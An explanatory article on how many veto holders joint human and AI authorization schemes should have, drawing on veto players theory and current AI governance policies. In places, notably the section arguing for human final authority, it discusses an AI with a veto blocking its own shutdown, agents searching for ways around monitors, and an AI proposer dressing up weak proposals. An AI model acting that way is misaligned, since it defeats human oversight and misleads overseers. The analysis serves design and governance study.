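# How many veto holders should a joint human and AI authorization scheme have

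## What a joint human and AI authorization scheme is

An authorization scheme is the rule that determines whose approval an action needs before anyone can carry it out. Banks have long asked for two signatures on large payments, and the United States requires more than one officer to launch a nuclear missile. A joint human and AI scheme applies the same idea where people and AI systems make a decision together. In some schemes the AI only proposes the action and a person approves it, while in others the AI's approval is also required. Choosing how many parties must agree is hard because each added approval makes it more likely that a good action will be blocked, as well as a bad one.

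### An invented case and the basic terms

In a hypothetical case, an electricity grid operator uses an AI agent, a program that can read data and issue commands on its own, to watch the network for intruders. At three in the morning, the agent finds signs of an attacker in the control system of a substation that supplies a hospital and several thousand homes, and it proposes to disconnect the substation. Delay would give a real attacker time to wreck transformers that take months to replace, but if the agent has misread a faulty software update, disconnecting the substation would black out a district needlessly. Three parties hold authorization keys: the duty engineer in the control room, the head of security, who is at home, and a second AI system that checks the agent's proposals.

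A key holder is a person, body or AI system whose approval the scheme counts. A veto holder is a key holder who can stop the action alone by refusing. Under a unanimity rule, every key holder must approve, so the engineer, the checking system and the head of security are all veto holders, and the substation stays connected if any of them refuses. A threshold rule, written k of n, requires approval from any k of the n key holders. Under a two-of-three rule, the engineer and the checking system can disconnect the substation even if the head of security objects, so the head of security has no veto.

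The default is what happens when the key holders do not agree or do not answer in time. In the grid case, the substation stays connected. The operator could have chosen the opposite default, and then a missed phone call would cut the power. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents inside companies, an action sent to a human for review continues if approved and ends if rejected. If the request times out, the action either ends or is held, depending on the organization's settings. One of the design's examples is restarting a safety-critical industrial process, where holding the action also has consequences.

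A false approval is a harmful action that the scheme lets through, here causing a blackout over a faulty update. A false block is a good action that the scheme stops, which here lets the intruder keep working. Gridlock is the inability to leave the default even when most key holders think it harmful. For example, if the attack has become obvious and the engineer and the checking system both want to disconnect the substation, a unanimity rule keeps it connected for as long as the head of security does not answer the phone.

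Other terms describe how a key can be used badly. Collusion means that key holders coordinate to approve or block against the interest of those they act for. For example, the engineer and the head of security might agree to refuse every disconnection before morning because outages count against their bonuses. Capture means that an outside party or a single insider gains control of how a key is used, as when the intruder steals the engineer's login or an administrator rewrites the checking system's instructions. A shared error is a mistake that several key holders make without coordinating, because it has a common cause. Both AI systems might misread the same log because they run on the same model. Deference means approving without making one's own judgment, as when an engineer approves only because the agent proposed it.

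### When a refusal is a veto

If the checking system puts "probable false alarm" on the engineer's screen but the engineer can press the button anyway, the system has only given advice. It holds a veto if the breaker will not open until the system sends its own approval.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes this distinction in a framework for high-risk automated systems. Under the framework, a negative output is a veto only if it can block the path the action would take. An output that only feeds into a later decision has a weaker kind of authority, and an output that no later step uses has none. A veto also covers only the path it blocks. The engineer's refusal stops the command from the control room, but a technician at the site could still open the breaker by hand, or a supplier could send the same command over a maintenance connection.

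Software can also fail to enforce a veto at all. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of approval steps in agent software, found four public workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out the protected action after the person had chosen Reject. It also found the opposite fault in seven of 300 paired tests of approval, where the approved work remained unfinished. Anyone designing a scheme with three key holders should probably first check that a single refusal blocks the action.

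An approval or refusal must also apply to the exact action the machine will perform. Otherwise, an engineer might approve disconnecting one feeder line while the command sent disconnects the whole substation. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway to prevent this. It turns the agent's request into a fixed description, shows it on the approver's phone, has the phone sign a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and then executes only the stored version.

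### Listed and effective veto holders

A scheme can list three key holders but depend on fewer. To find the actual number, Wu and colleagues ask who can cause the action by any route. Their central concept is the trust domain, a boundary within which approvers share administration, update channels, ownership of keys or exposure to compromise. Two approvers in the same trust domain count as one.

To apply the method, the analyst first defines the action as a change of state (the breaker opens) and lists every route to it, including software updates, password recovery, overrides and maintenance access. For each route w, the analyst writes down Req(w), the set of trust domains whose decisions that route needs. The analyst then removes any set that contains a smaller set on the list. The remaining sets are the smallest coalitions that can make the action happen.

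The worked example is a device that signs documents. On the ordinary route, one domain, C, issues the command and another, B, accepts or refuses it, so signing needs both. But an administrator, A, can install maintenance firmware and use it to sign. Two coalitions can therefore produce a signature, {C, B} and {A}. A diagram of the normal workflow would show two-party control because it would leave out A's route.

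The grid scheme's three approvals can likewise come from fewer than three domains. Suppose the operator's IT department can reset the logins of both the engineer and the head of security, and an outside supplier sends updates to the checking system. IT can then approve in both their names and the supplier can produce the third approval, so two domains are enough to open the breaker. If the supplier also runs the login service, it can produce all three approvals, and one domain is enough.

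Shared administration does not, however, make approval any easier to get on an ordinary night, because the engineer, the head of security and the checking system can each still refuse or fail to answer. The operator may therefore face the delays of three vetoes with the protection of only one.

Wu and colleagues test whether a veto is independent of another party by asking whether that party can change the veto's rule, supply all the inputs required for approval, switch the veto off, or bypass it. The second possibility is easy to miss. If a checking system approves whenever the alarm log shows an intrusion, and the proposing agent writes that log, the agent controls the decision even if nobody can tamper with the system.

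These results come from models and do not measure how often deployed systems lose vetoes this way. The three researchers work for a security company, Havenlon, and also applied the method to its protocol, where the ordinary route needs five trust domains and a route that begins by replacing a certificate needs three. They state that the analysis does not show resistance to collusion or to failures with a common cause.

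A designer wants to know the effective number of veto holders, meaning how many key holders can change the outcome by separate judgment, rather than how many the scheme lists. Counting trust domains helps to expose keys that only look separate, but key holders under separate control may still not judge separately. Two AI systems under different administrators may make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. An engineer who always follows the checking system also adds no judgment, even if nobody else can use that engineer's login.

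### Who can stop whom

People use "joint control" for at least three different arrangements. In one, a human can stop an AI. For example, an agent announces that it will disconnect a substation in sixty seconds, and an engineer can cancel. In another, an AI can stop a human, so the engineer orders the disconnection and a checking system can block the command. In a third, both must approve, and the breaker stays closed until the engineer and the checking system have each authorized the disconnection.

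The rules give different results when one party doesn't respond. If the agent can act unless the engineer objects before a countdown ends, it disconnects the substation when the engineer is away. If the checking system can only object, the engineer's order goes through when that system is offline. If both must approve, the substation stays connected when either is absent.

Most software that asks for human approval is a stricter version of the human stop. The agent waits for a yes, but the person can still act without the agent, so only the person holds a veto. Giving the AI a veto too is a much larger step. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats a system whose design blocks human decisions from taking effect as undermining the core of meaningful human control, the principle that people keep final authority over crucial choices. That objection applies to the AI stop and, by the same reasoning,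 to the rule that needs both, but not to the human stop.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, comes close to requiring approval from both a human and an AI. When the system refers an action to a person, the person's approval changes the recorded state, but a policy engine then evaluates the action again and may still deny it. The second approval therefore depends more on written rules than on an AI's judgment of the case.

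Requiring every key in order to act usually gives each holder the power to prevent action. If disconnection needs approval from the engineer, the head of security and the checking system, the lack of any one approval prevents it. Designers sometimes want the joint requirement but overlook the vetoes it creates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this problem among states, in a proposal for AI chips that enforce agreed rules. If every approver must consent to a change in the rules, any one of them can in effect veto the operations of a whole industry. The paper considers accepting this as a virtue, since frontier AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. It also describes a milder default, in which baseline rules always allow small computations.

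A holder cannot prevent the action if another route avoids that key, if someone else has an override, or if the scheme counts silence as consent. Once the substation is disconnected, being disconnected becomes the default, so any one holder can keep the power off if reconnection needs the same three approvals.

### How far such schemes exist

Human approval of AI actions is common, but as of the end of 2026, a formal AI veto over human decisions in high-stakes matters is mostly a proposal.

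Agents now pause for approval before they send money, delete files or email outsiders, as Pollishetty and Cargill describe, though the approver is sometimes another program. Cosmic, a software company, reports that in research by the AI developer Anthropic, 73% of agents' tool calls (single uses of outside software) appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A human in the loop may be watching without holding a veto, so 73% is better read as an upper bound on the share of calls that a human could veto. For actions such as payments, deletions and deployments, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the owner approve again at the time of the action, because a consent screen at the start does not allow anyone to intervene later.

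Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for a designated person who can question and override the output of high-risk systems. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a Malaysian proposal that would require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to overrule. Some designers go further and give the machine no power to refuse. *AllotNet* (2026), a system for allocating humanitarian aid, may rank cases and queue them for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own."

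*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior staff at the companies building the most advanced AI still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but that people review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. These companies also have AI monitors that block actions, but the monitors act on other AI systems, generally blocking one action at a time, and an agent can keep looking for a way around them.

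Industrial interlocks have blocked human commands under fixed conditions for decades. The clearest newer examples guard digital money. Locked Money offers a vault that needs one human and one AI signature. Blockaid's *Cosigner* is an automated signer for wallets that need several signatures. It simulates each transaction and withholds its signature if the result looks malicious or breaks the customer's policy. Blockaid's customers keep an override key that can replace the machine's approval. An organization that controls both this key and the human signatures can complete a payment by itself, so the machine's refusal is an obstacle rather than a strict veto.

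The best-known examples come from boardrooms, where the AI has usually had less than a veto. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an AI board member named SKAI with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). The fund's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI beside seven people, so its vote can block a decision only if the board needs unanimity. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law, and that SKAI remains as a pilot. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, came closer to giving an AI a veto in 2014. Its algorithm served mostly to block investments, and the firm would not invest if the algorithm found red flags. The firm had stopped using it by 2019 (Fortune, 2019).

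## What veto players theory predicts

AI vetoes are still rare, so there is little direct evidence of what adding one does. Governments, however, have long divided the power to approve among presidents, chambers and parties. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and expanded it in his book *Veto Players* (2002). Its main claim is that policy becomes harder to change as more players must agree and as their preferences move further apart. Tsebelis wrote about legislatures and coalitions, so applying the theory to AI is an inference.

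### Who counts as a veto player

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, much like a veto holder in an authorization scheme. Institutional veto players, such as the US House, Senate and president, get their power from a constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. No constitution lists them, but each can usually stop a policy by threatening to leave the government, and their number changes with the coalition. An authorization scheme can also have unwritten vetoes. For example, a grid operator's rules may list three veto holders, but a supplier could also stop a decision by threatening to withdraw its technical support.

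An official's title does not reliably show whether they hold a veto. France's president is powerful but cannot veto ordinary laws, so Tsebelis does not count the president as a veto player on those laws. Government ordinances do need the president's signature. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes how President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a hostile right-wing majority. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

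The theory measures how easily a system can leave the status quo. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term, because doing nothing does not always preserve the present state. He takes no side on whether leaving the status quo is good. Whether people want the current policy to be easy to change will depend on whether they like it.

### The win set, the core and absorption

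Suppose the grid operator has to decide how strictly to filter remote connections to its substations. The present setting is 0, higher numbers are stricter and negative numbers are looser. The duty engineer's ideal setting is 4, the head of security's is 6 and the checking AI's is 10. All three must approve a change, and each prefers whichever setting is closer to their ideal.

The engineer's ideal setting is 4 steps from the present one, so the engineer will accept any setting within 4 steps of the ideal, from 0 to 8. In general, when the status quo is s, a holder with ideal point x accepts everything between s and 2x − s. The head of security therefore accepts settings up to 12, and the AI up to 20.

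The win set is the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Here it runs from 0 to 8, because the engineer refuses anything higher. Tsebelis uses the size of the win set to measure how stable a policy is. When the set is small, few proposals can pass, and those that can are close to the status quo.

The effect of a fourth veto holder depends on where that holder's ideal point lies:

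| Fourth holder's ideal | Settings the fourth holder accepts | Win set for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| −2 | −4 to 0 | empty |

A new veto holder can never enlarge the win set, because the first three also accept any proposal that all four accept. The holder at 5 does not shrink it either, and Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. If the engineer at 4 and the AI at 10 both prefer a new setting to the old one, so does anyone whose ideal lies between theirs, whatever the old setting was.

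Tsebelis proves the same rule for policies with several dimensions, such as a budget that covers both defense and pensions. A newcomer whose ideal point lies inside the area that the existing players' ideal points span can never block a change that they all want. Suppose the existing players all prefer some policy X to the status quo. Draw a line halfway between the two policies, at right angles to the path that joins them. The existing players' ideal points all lie on X's side of the line, so the whole area they span does too. A newcomer whose ideal point is in that area is therefore closer to X than to the status quo, and also prefers X.

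The unanimity core is the set of policies that the players would not unanimously agree to change. In the example it runs from 4 to 10. If the filter is already at 7, the engineer will refuse to make it stricter and the AI will refuse to loosen it. The core depends only on the two outermost veto holders, so twenty people whose ideals ranged from 4 to 10 would have the same core as the engineer and the AI. Replacing the engineer with someone whose ideal is 1 would widen the core to 1 through 10 without adding a veto holder. The number of veto holders is therefore a poor guide to how hard change will be unless the designer also knows how far apart their ideals are.

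### Committees and thresholds

A single key may belong to a group. If a security committee has members at 1, 4 and 9 and decides by majority, it accepts the same settings as one person at 4, since the middle member is always part of the majority. If the committee needs unanimity, the member at 1 limits how far it will go.

Groups become less predictable when a proposal involves several issues, because different majorities can form around different packages. A committee may then accept some packages that a single person at its center would refuse. Tsebelis limits the range of possible outcomes using the yolk, a small region in the middle of the members' ideal points. If the yolk has radius r and its center lies a distance d from the status quo, everything the committee could accept lies within d + 2r of the yolk's center. A more divided group tends to have a larger yolk, so under majority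 rule its approval is easier to win. Under a supermajority requirement, internal division makes change harder.

The theory also predicts the effect of threshold rules. If any two of the three original holders can change the filter, the head of security and the AI can outvote the engineer, and the win set grows from 0–8 to 0–12. But this advantage shrinks when people do not answer. If the head of security is unreachable, both of the others must agree, and the limit falls back to 8. Tsebelis found the same problem in the European Parliament, where some amendments need a majority of all members, including those who are absent. With a quarter of the members absent, an amendment needs two thirds of those present, and with half absent it needs all of them.

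The number of vetoes can also vary with the kind of decision. Countries with many veto players often leave interest rates to a central bank, whose board decides by simple majority, because the ordinary political process would be too slow.

### The power to propose

The win set contains the changes that could pass. The agenda setter, the player who makes an offer that the others can only accept or refuse, largely determines which one does.

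Suppose that only the engineer at 4 and the AI at 10 hold vetoes. If the engineer proposes, the engineer can get 4, because the AI will accept a setting that is closer to 10 than 0 is. If the AI proposes and the engineer can only accept or refuse, the AI can get almost 8, which leaves the engineer nearly as far from 4 as before, despite having a full veto. This is an inference from the theory, but it bears on the most common arrangement today, in which an agent proposes and a person approves.

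The result would also be hard to reverse. A setting just under 8 lies inside the core, so the engineer cannot get the filter back to 4 if loosening it needs the AI's consent. The engineer would do better if they could amend proposals, or refuse the first offer in the hope of a second, but the calculation assumes that neither is possible.

In *Veto players, policy change, and institutional design*, Dragu and Simpson consider two veto players who want change in the same direction but are unsure of each other's preferences. They conclude that the best arrangement for the two players is to adopt the ideal policy of the one closer to the status quo. In the example, that policy is the engineer's 4, so the operator could let the engineer choose the setting and the AI accept or refuse it.

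According to the notes on *Veto Players* at Wikisum, a website that summarizes academic books, the proposer's advantage shrinks as the win set does. If the operator adds a veto holder at 1, the engineer and the AI would both propose a setting just under 2, so it would hardly matter which of them went first. An extra veto can therefore protect the engineer from an AI proposer, though it would also rule out the setting the engineer wanted.

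Whoever interprets a policy also gains power when there are many vetoes. Tsebelis argues that courts have more freedom to interpret laws in such systems because politicians cannot agree on a new law to correct them. By analogy, suppose an AI agent applies a vague rule about how strict the filter should be. It could read the rule as allowing any strictness from 4 to 10, and the veto holders could not unanimously agree to correct it.

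### When the disagreement is about facts

The filter example suits the theory because the filter has many possible settings and the holders want different ones. The decision to disconnect a substation has only two options, and the engineer, the head of security and the checking AI may all want to keep attackers out and the power on, and differ only in what they know.

Suppose they all agree that a needless blackout does 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a real attacker connected does 4 units more harm than disconnecting. If p is the probability that the attack is real, disconnecting is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. An engineer who puts the chance at 10% will refuse, and an AI that puts it at 40% will approve. The two differ only in their estimate of p, so a call to the software supplier about last night's update could be enough to bring them into agreement.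 An analyst who used the theory mechanically would place them far apart and look for a compromise, even though they don't need one and there may be no halfway option.

Ganghof (2003) makes a similar point about governments in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. He distinguishes outcome preferences, the results players want, from policy preferences, the measures they favor. Policy preferences depend partly on beliefs about what each measure will achieve, so they can change quickly even if a player's goals do not.

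Tsebelis took the response to the US tax reform of 1986 as a sign that governments with few internal divisions adapt more easily to a shock. Other rich countries cut their own tax rates after the reform, and the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts, although they did not in principle favor lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof objects that this does not explain why left-wing parties wanted the cuts at all. He attributes the cuts to a change in finance ministers' beliefs about what high tax rates would do. If beliefs converged across countries, they may also have converged among the veto players within each country, and then the number of vetoes would have made little difference.

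Shared goals do not guarantee agreement on policy, however. German parties and constitutional judges both support taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties also have to think about budgets and elections, while the judges have to reach a legally defensible result. The court became an important veto player in tax policy. A checking AI could disagree with the grid's staff in the same way. Even if the operator gave it the staff's goals, it might refuse what they approve because it has to follow a written policy and they have to answer to customers.

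The absorption rule is the part of the theory that applies least well to authorization schemes. Under the theory's assumptions, a second engineer who wants the same things as the first adds nothing. In a real control room, the second engineer might notice a faulty software update that the first one missed and prevent a false approval. How often this happens depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, which the theory does not address. A designer should therefore not remove a key just because its holder wants the same things as the others.

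The theory is a better guide when the choice is a matter of degree and the veto holders have different aims. Such choices might include how much money an agent may spend without asking, or how much risk a company will accept before releasing a model.

### Finding the veto players and their preferences

Even for governments, it is often unclear who the veto players are and what they want. Ganghof warns that a researcher who is flexible enough about both can explain almost any outcome by vetoes. In one study of pension reform, the powerful British government made significant concessions, which is unexpected in a system with few vetoes. The study then treated parts of the government as separate veto players, which made the concessions fit the explanation.

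Preferences are harder to establish because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers often infer them from the same behavior they want to explain, which makes the argument circular. An operator could make this mistake by inferring from an AI key holder's refusals that it is very cautious, then citing that caution to explain the refusals. Testing the key holder on cases with known answers would be more informative.

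Ganghof also doubts that all veto players use their power in the same way. In Tsebelis's theory, a player accepts any improvement on the status quo. But an opposition party may refuse a modest improvement because the government would get the credit for it. Ganghof describes this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the farthest a new policy can be from a player's ideal and still be accepted, divided by the distance between that ideal and the status quo. With a ratio of 1, players behave as Tsebelis assumes.

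In the filter example, the engineer at 4 accepts settings up to 8 if the ratio is 1. An engineer who expects blame for any change that goes wrong might have a ratio of 0.5 and accept only settings between 2 and 6, so the AI proposer could get 6 at most. If managers instead reward the engineer for approving things quickly, the ratio might rise to 1.25, and the AI could get almost 9. Judged by the filter setting alone, that is worse for the engineer than no change. The strength of a formal veto can therefore depend on the incentives of the person who holds it.

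These difficulties lead Ganghof to question whether anyone can properly test the theory. When Tsebelis compared its predictions with the labor laws European governments passed, he had to rely on experts' rough ratings of parties from left to right. Ganghof argues that if the predictions had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the ratings. He suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when combined with assumptions about what the players want. The theory is probably most useful to a designer for finding out which veto holder limits a decision and who gains from making the proposal.

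### When a veto improves the proposal

Tsebelis's theory takes the possible policies as given. In practice someone has to develop them, and a proposer who expects a veto may work harder. Hirsch and Shotts (2025) model this possibility in *Veto Players and Policy Development*.

In the model, a policy has a position y and a quality q. The players disagree about position, but all of them value quality, which might mean lower costs or better administration. A player with ideal point x gets a payoff of q − (x − y)². Two developers with opposite aims can each write a proposal, and producing each unit of quality subtracts α from the developer's payoff. Because α is above 2, developers add quality only to get a proposal adopted. A decisionmaker with an ideal point of 0 then picks a proposal, and a veto player on each side can block it.

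Suppose that the developers' ideals are −6 and 6, the veto players' are −3 and 3, the status quo is −2, and α is 3. The developer at 6 is the one who most wants change, but the veto player at −3 is fairly happy with things as they are. To win that player over, the developer has to offer quality in return for each step to the right. The best position for the developer turns out to be a weighted average of the two ideals:

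y = (1/α) × 6 + (1 − 1/α) × (−3) = 2 − 2 = 0

Moving the policy from −2 to 0 increases its distance from the veto player from 1 step to 3, a loss to the veto player of 3² − 1² = 8. The developer must therefore supply 8 units of quality. The decisionmaker's payoff rises from −4 under the status quo to 8. The other developer stays out because a proposal good enough to win would take too many resources to develop.

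With no veto players, the two developers would compete only for the decisionmaker's approval, and Hirsch and Shotts's formula gives the decisionmaker an average payoff of about 4.9. The decisionmaker therefore gets a better result with the vetoes, despite having less freedom.

The benefit disappears if the veto players are too extreme. With their ideals at −6 and 6, neither developer finds it worthwhile to produce enough quality, and the policy stays at −2. Vetoes also don't help if the status quo is already moderate. If it is 0 and the veto players are back at −3 and 3, nobody has enough reason to develop a proposal, and the decisionmaker loses the gains from competition. Very moderate veto players do harm too, because they weaken the competition without demanding much in return. As in Tsebelis's theory, adding veto players between the outermost ones has no effect.

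The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 US senators block most bills. Hirsch and Shotts use the model to explain why centrist senators long supported it and why that support may fade as the parties move apart. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) also finds that vetoes can help bring about change, in that case by weakening special interests.

In the grid example, the model implies that a demanding engineer could get better proposals from the AI agent. The agent might propose isolating one line instead of disconnecting the whole substation, and include evidence of an intruder and a tested plan for restoring power. For this to happen, the agent would have to gain enough from approval to do the extra work, and the engineer would have to recognize a good proposal. The model assumes that everyone can see a proposal's quality. If the agent can make a weak proposal look thorough,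 the engineer's veto may instead give it a reason to do that.

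## The case for a single veto held by humans

In veto players theory, a veto has the same effect whoever holds it. Many people who work on AI policy think who holds a veto matters more than how many vetoes there are. In their view, an AI may advise or propose, but a person should make the final decision to approve or reject.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls human control "non-negotiable." The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants people to have the authority and capacity to override AI systems, and operators to be able to shut powerful ones down promptly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sets a similar goal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which describes a technology "explicitly designed only to serve humanity."

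On this view, human approval should be both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if the action cannot happen without it, which gives the person a veto. It is sufficient if no other person or system can stop the action once the person has approved, so no AI has a veto. A scheme can meet one condition without the other. If the breaker needs approval from both the engineer and the checking AI, the engineer's approval is necessary but not sufficient. A policy that only requires human approval therefore leaves room for an AI veto, though readers often take it to exclude one.

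### Why people should have the last word

When a decision goes badly wrong, a court, a parliament or an employer needs somebody to hold responsible. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, telling senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, also argues that machines cannot replicate common sense or moral judgment. Accountability is the stronger reason for a human veto, because it would still matter if an AI judged better than any person.

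When an AI holds a veto, a human still has to approve each action and answers for it, but there is a gap in accountability when the AI blocks one. If the checking AI keeps the substation connected and an intruder wrecks the transformers, the engineer can fairly say they tried to disconnect it. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that responsibility can extend to the people who design, buy and deploy a system. Military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply those distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. That would narrow the gap, but a procurement officer who followed every rule may still be unable to explain why the AI blocked a particular action.

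Supporters of human control also appeal to legitimacy. People disagree about what is right, and they settle many of those disagreements through institutions they can vote out, sue or reform. An AI's refusals depend on its training, so the company that trains it gains some say over every decision the AI can block. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

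This objection is weaker against a veto that an institution grants and can take back. Legislatures already give courts the power to block government decisions, and they could in principle give an AI a similar power. The Future of Life Institute's declaration seems to allow for this, since it leaves people to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions. But it also calls for people to be able to override AI systems, and a refusal that the engineer can override is only advice. Human control can be undemocratic too. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that China gives the authority to launch nuclear weapons to one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

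A more serious worry is that an AI could block its human overseers. Pistillo and colleagues include shutting down AI agents and training runs among the decisions that companies might reserve for people. A faulty or disloyal AI with a veto over those decisions could keep itself running. It could also block its own removal from the scheme if changes required every key holder's consent. Testing cannot yet rule out that an AI is faulty or disloyal. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

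Attackers could also mislead a loyal AI. An intruder who made the grid's logs look harmless might get the checking AI to keep the substation connected. AI Frontiers makes the same point about nuclear decisions, where opponents would try to manipulate the data the system received. It also cites simulated crises at King's College London in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That result is a good reason not to let a model order a launch, but it is weak evidence against giving a model only the power to refuse one.

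The remaining argument is that a single authority acts faster and leaves subordinates less doubt about which order is valid. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and consider a response, and hypersonic weapons cut this to less than ten. An AI veto would add a step and, if the AI refused, perhaps a dispute over whether the president's order was valid. But the need for speed doesn't show that the single key holder should be human. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company that cared only about speed would remove the person.

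### What existing policies rule out

The best-known official statement of this view came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes the nonbinding agreement as a commitment that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. Both wordings make human approval necessary but leave open whether a machine could stop a launch that a president had ordered. Such a machine would not be deciding to use nuclear weapons, but a president whose order it blocked might reasonably feel that human control had been lost.

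AI Frontiers summarizes Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 as a call to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. That too guarantees a human role without ruling out an AI veto.

France, Britain and the United States had made a broader commitment in a 2022 United Nations working paper to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, but an AI that blocked an order on its own would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version, as Shanahan points out, does not mention nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still treats human launch authority as a broad political principle that needs operational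 safeguards.

For other weapons, US policy guarantees less human control. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." As Santoro notes in the Modern War Institute essay, the directive does not require a person to approve every use of force. It therefore does not guarantee that a human can veto any given strike, and it does not forbid giving an AI a veto.

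Microsoft AI released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

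A model that must accept shutdown cannot veto its own shutdown, but it could still hold a veto over other things. Suppose a bank requires a Microsoft model's signature on large payments. If the model refuses to sign and the bank switches it off, the payment still cannot go through because the signature is missing. To rule out an AI veto, the bank would also need a way to make large payments without the model's signature.

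OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, mainly addresses whose instructions a model should follow. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already ranked instructions in a "chain of command," and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

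That ranking allows an AI veto. If the grid operator built a checking system on an OpenAI model and told it to withhold approval from doubtful disconnections, the model could refuse the engineer and still be following its instructions. The ranking also doesn't guarantee a human veto over each action, because an operator could tell a model to act without asking first. People at OpenAI make the final decisions about the boundaries, so a refusal that looks to a user like the model's own decision may be the company's.

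### What AI companies reserve for people

AI companies could make a stronger commitment by listing the decisions that no AI may make for them. In a November 2026 study, Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions the leading companies would reserve for humans however capable AI became. Today, senior staff including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the most consequential decisions. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that month that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions," but it has not said which.

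Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list might include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and pausing development because of a risk assessment. A classification of AI research tasks by the research organization Epoch AI covers choices such as which experiment to run next, but leaves out safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

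Present practice may not last. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors, without human direction or authorization, in 2027 or 2028. A human veto that rests on custom could disappear gradually, without anybody deciding to abolish it. A published list would make that harder, but it would establish only that human approval is necessary. The company would still have to say whether an AI could block what its executives approved.

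### One person as a single point of failure

If one engineer's approval is enough to open the breaker, then a mistake by that engineer, a stolen login or a threat to the engineer's family could open it too. And if the engineer falls asleep, a good action may not happen at all. Requiring a second person's approval would guard against some of these failures without necessarily giving an AI a veto.

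Time pressure makes a lone human even less useful. In the Modern War Institute essay, Santoro argues that last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest. Suppose soldiers who have heard only that a threat involves a white van see one and have to judge from its movements and surroundings whether it is dangerous. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, a model could learn them too. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a stressed person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. Santoro would have commanders decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing each target.

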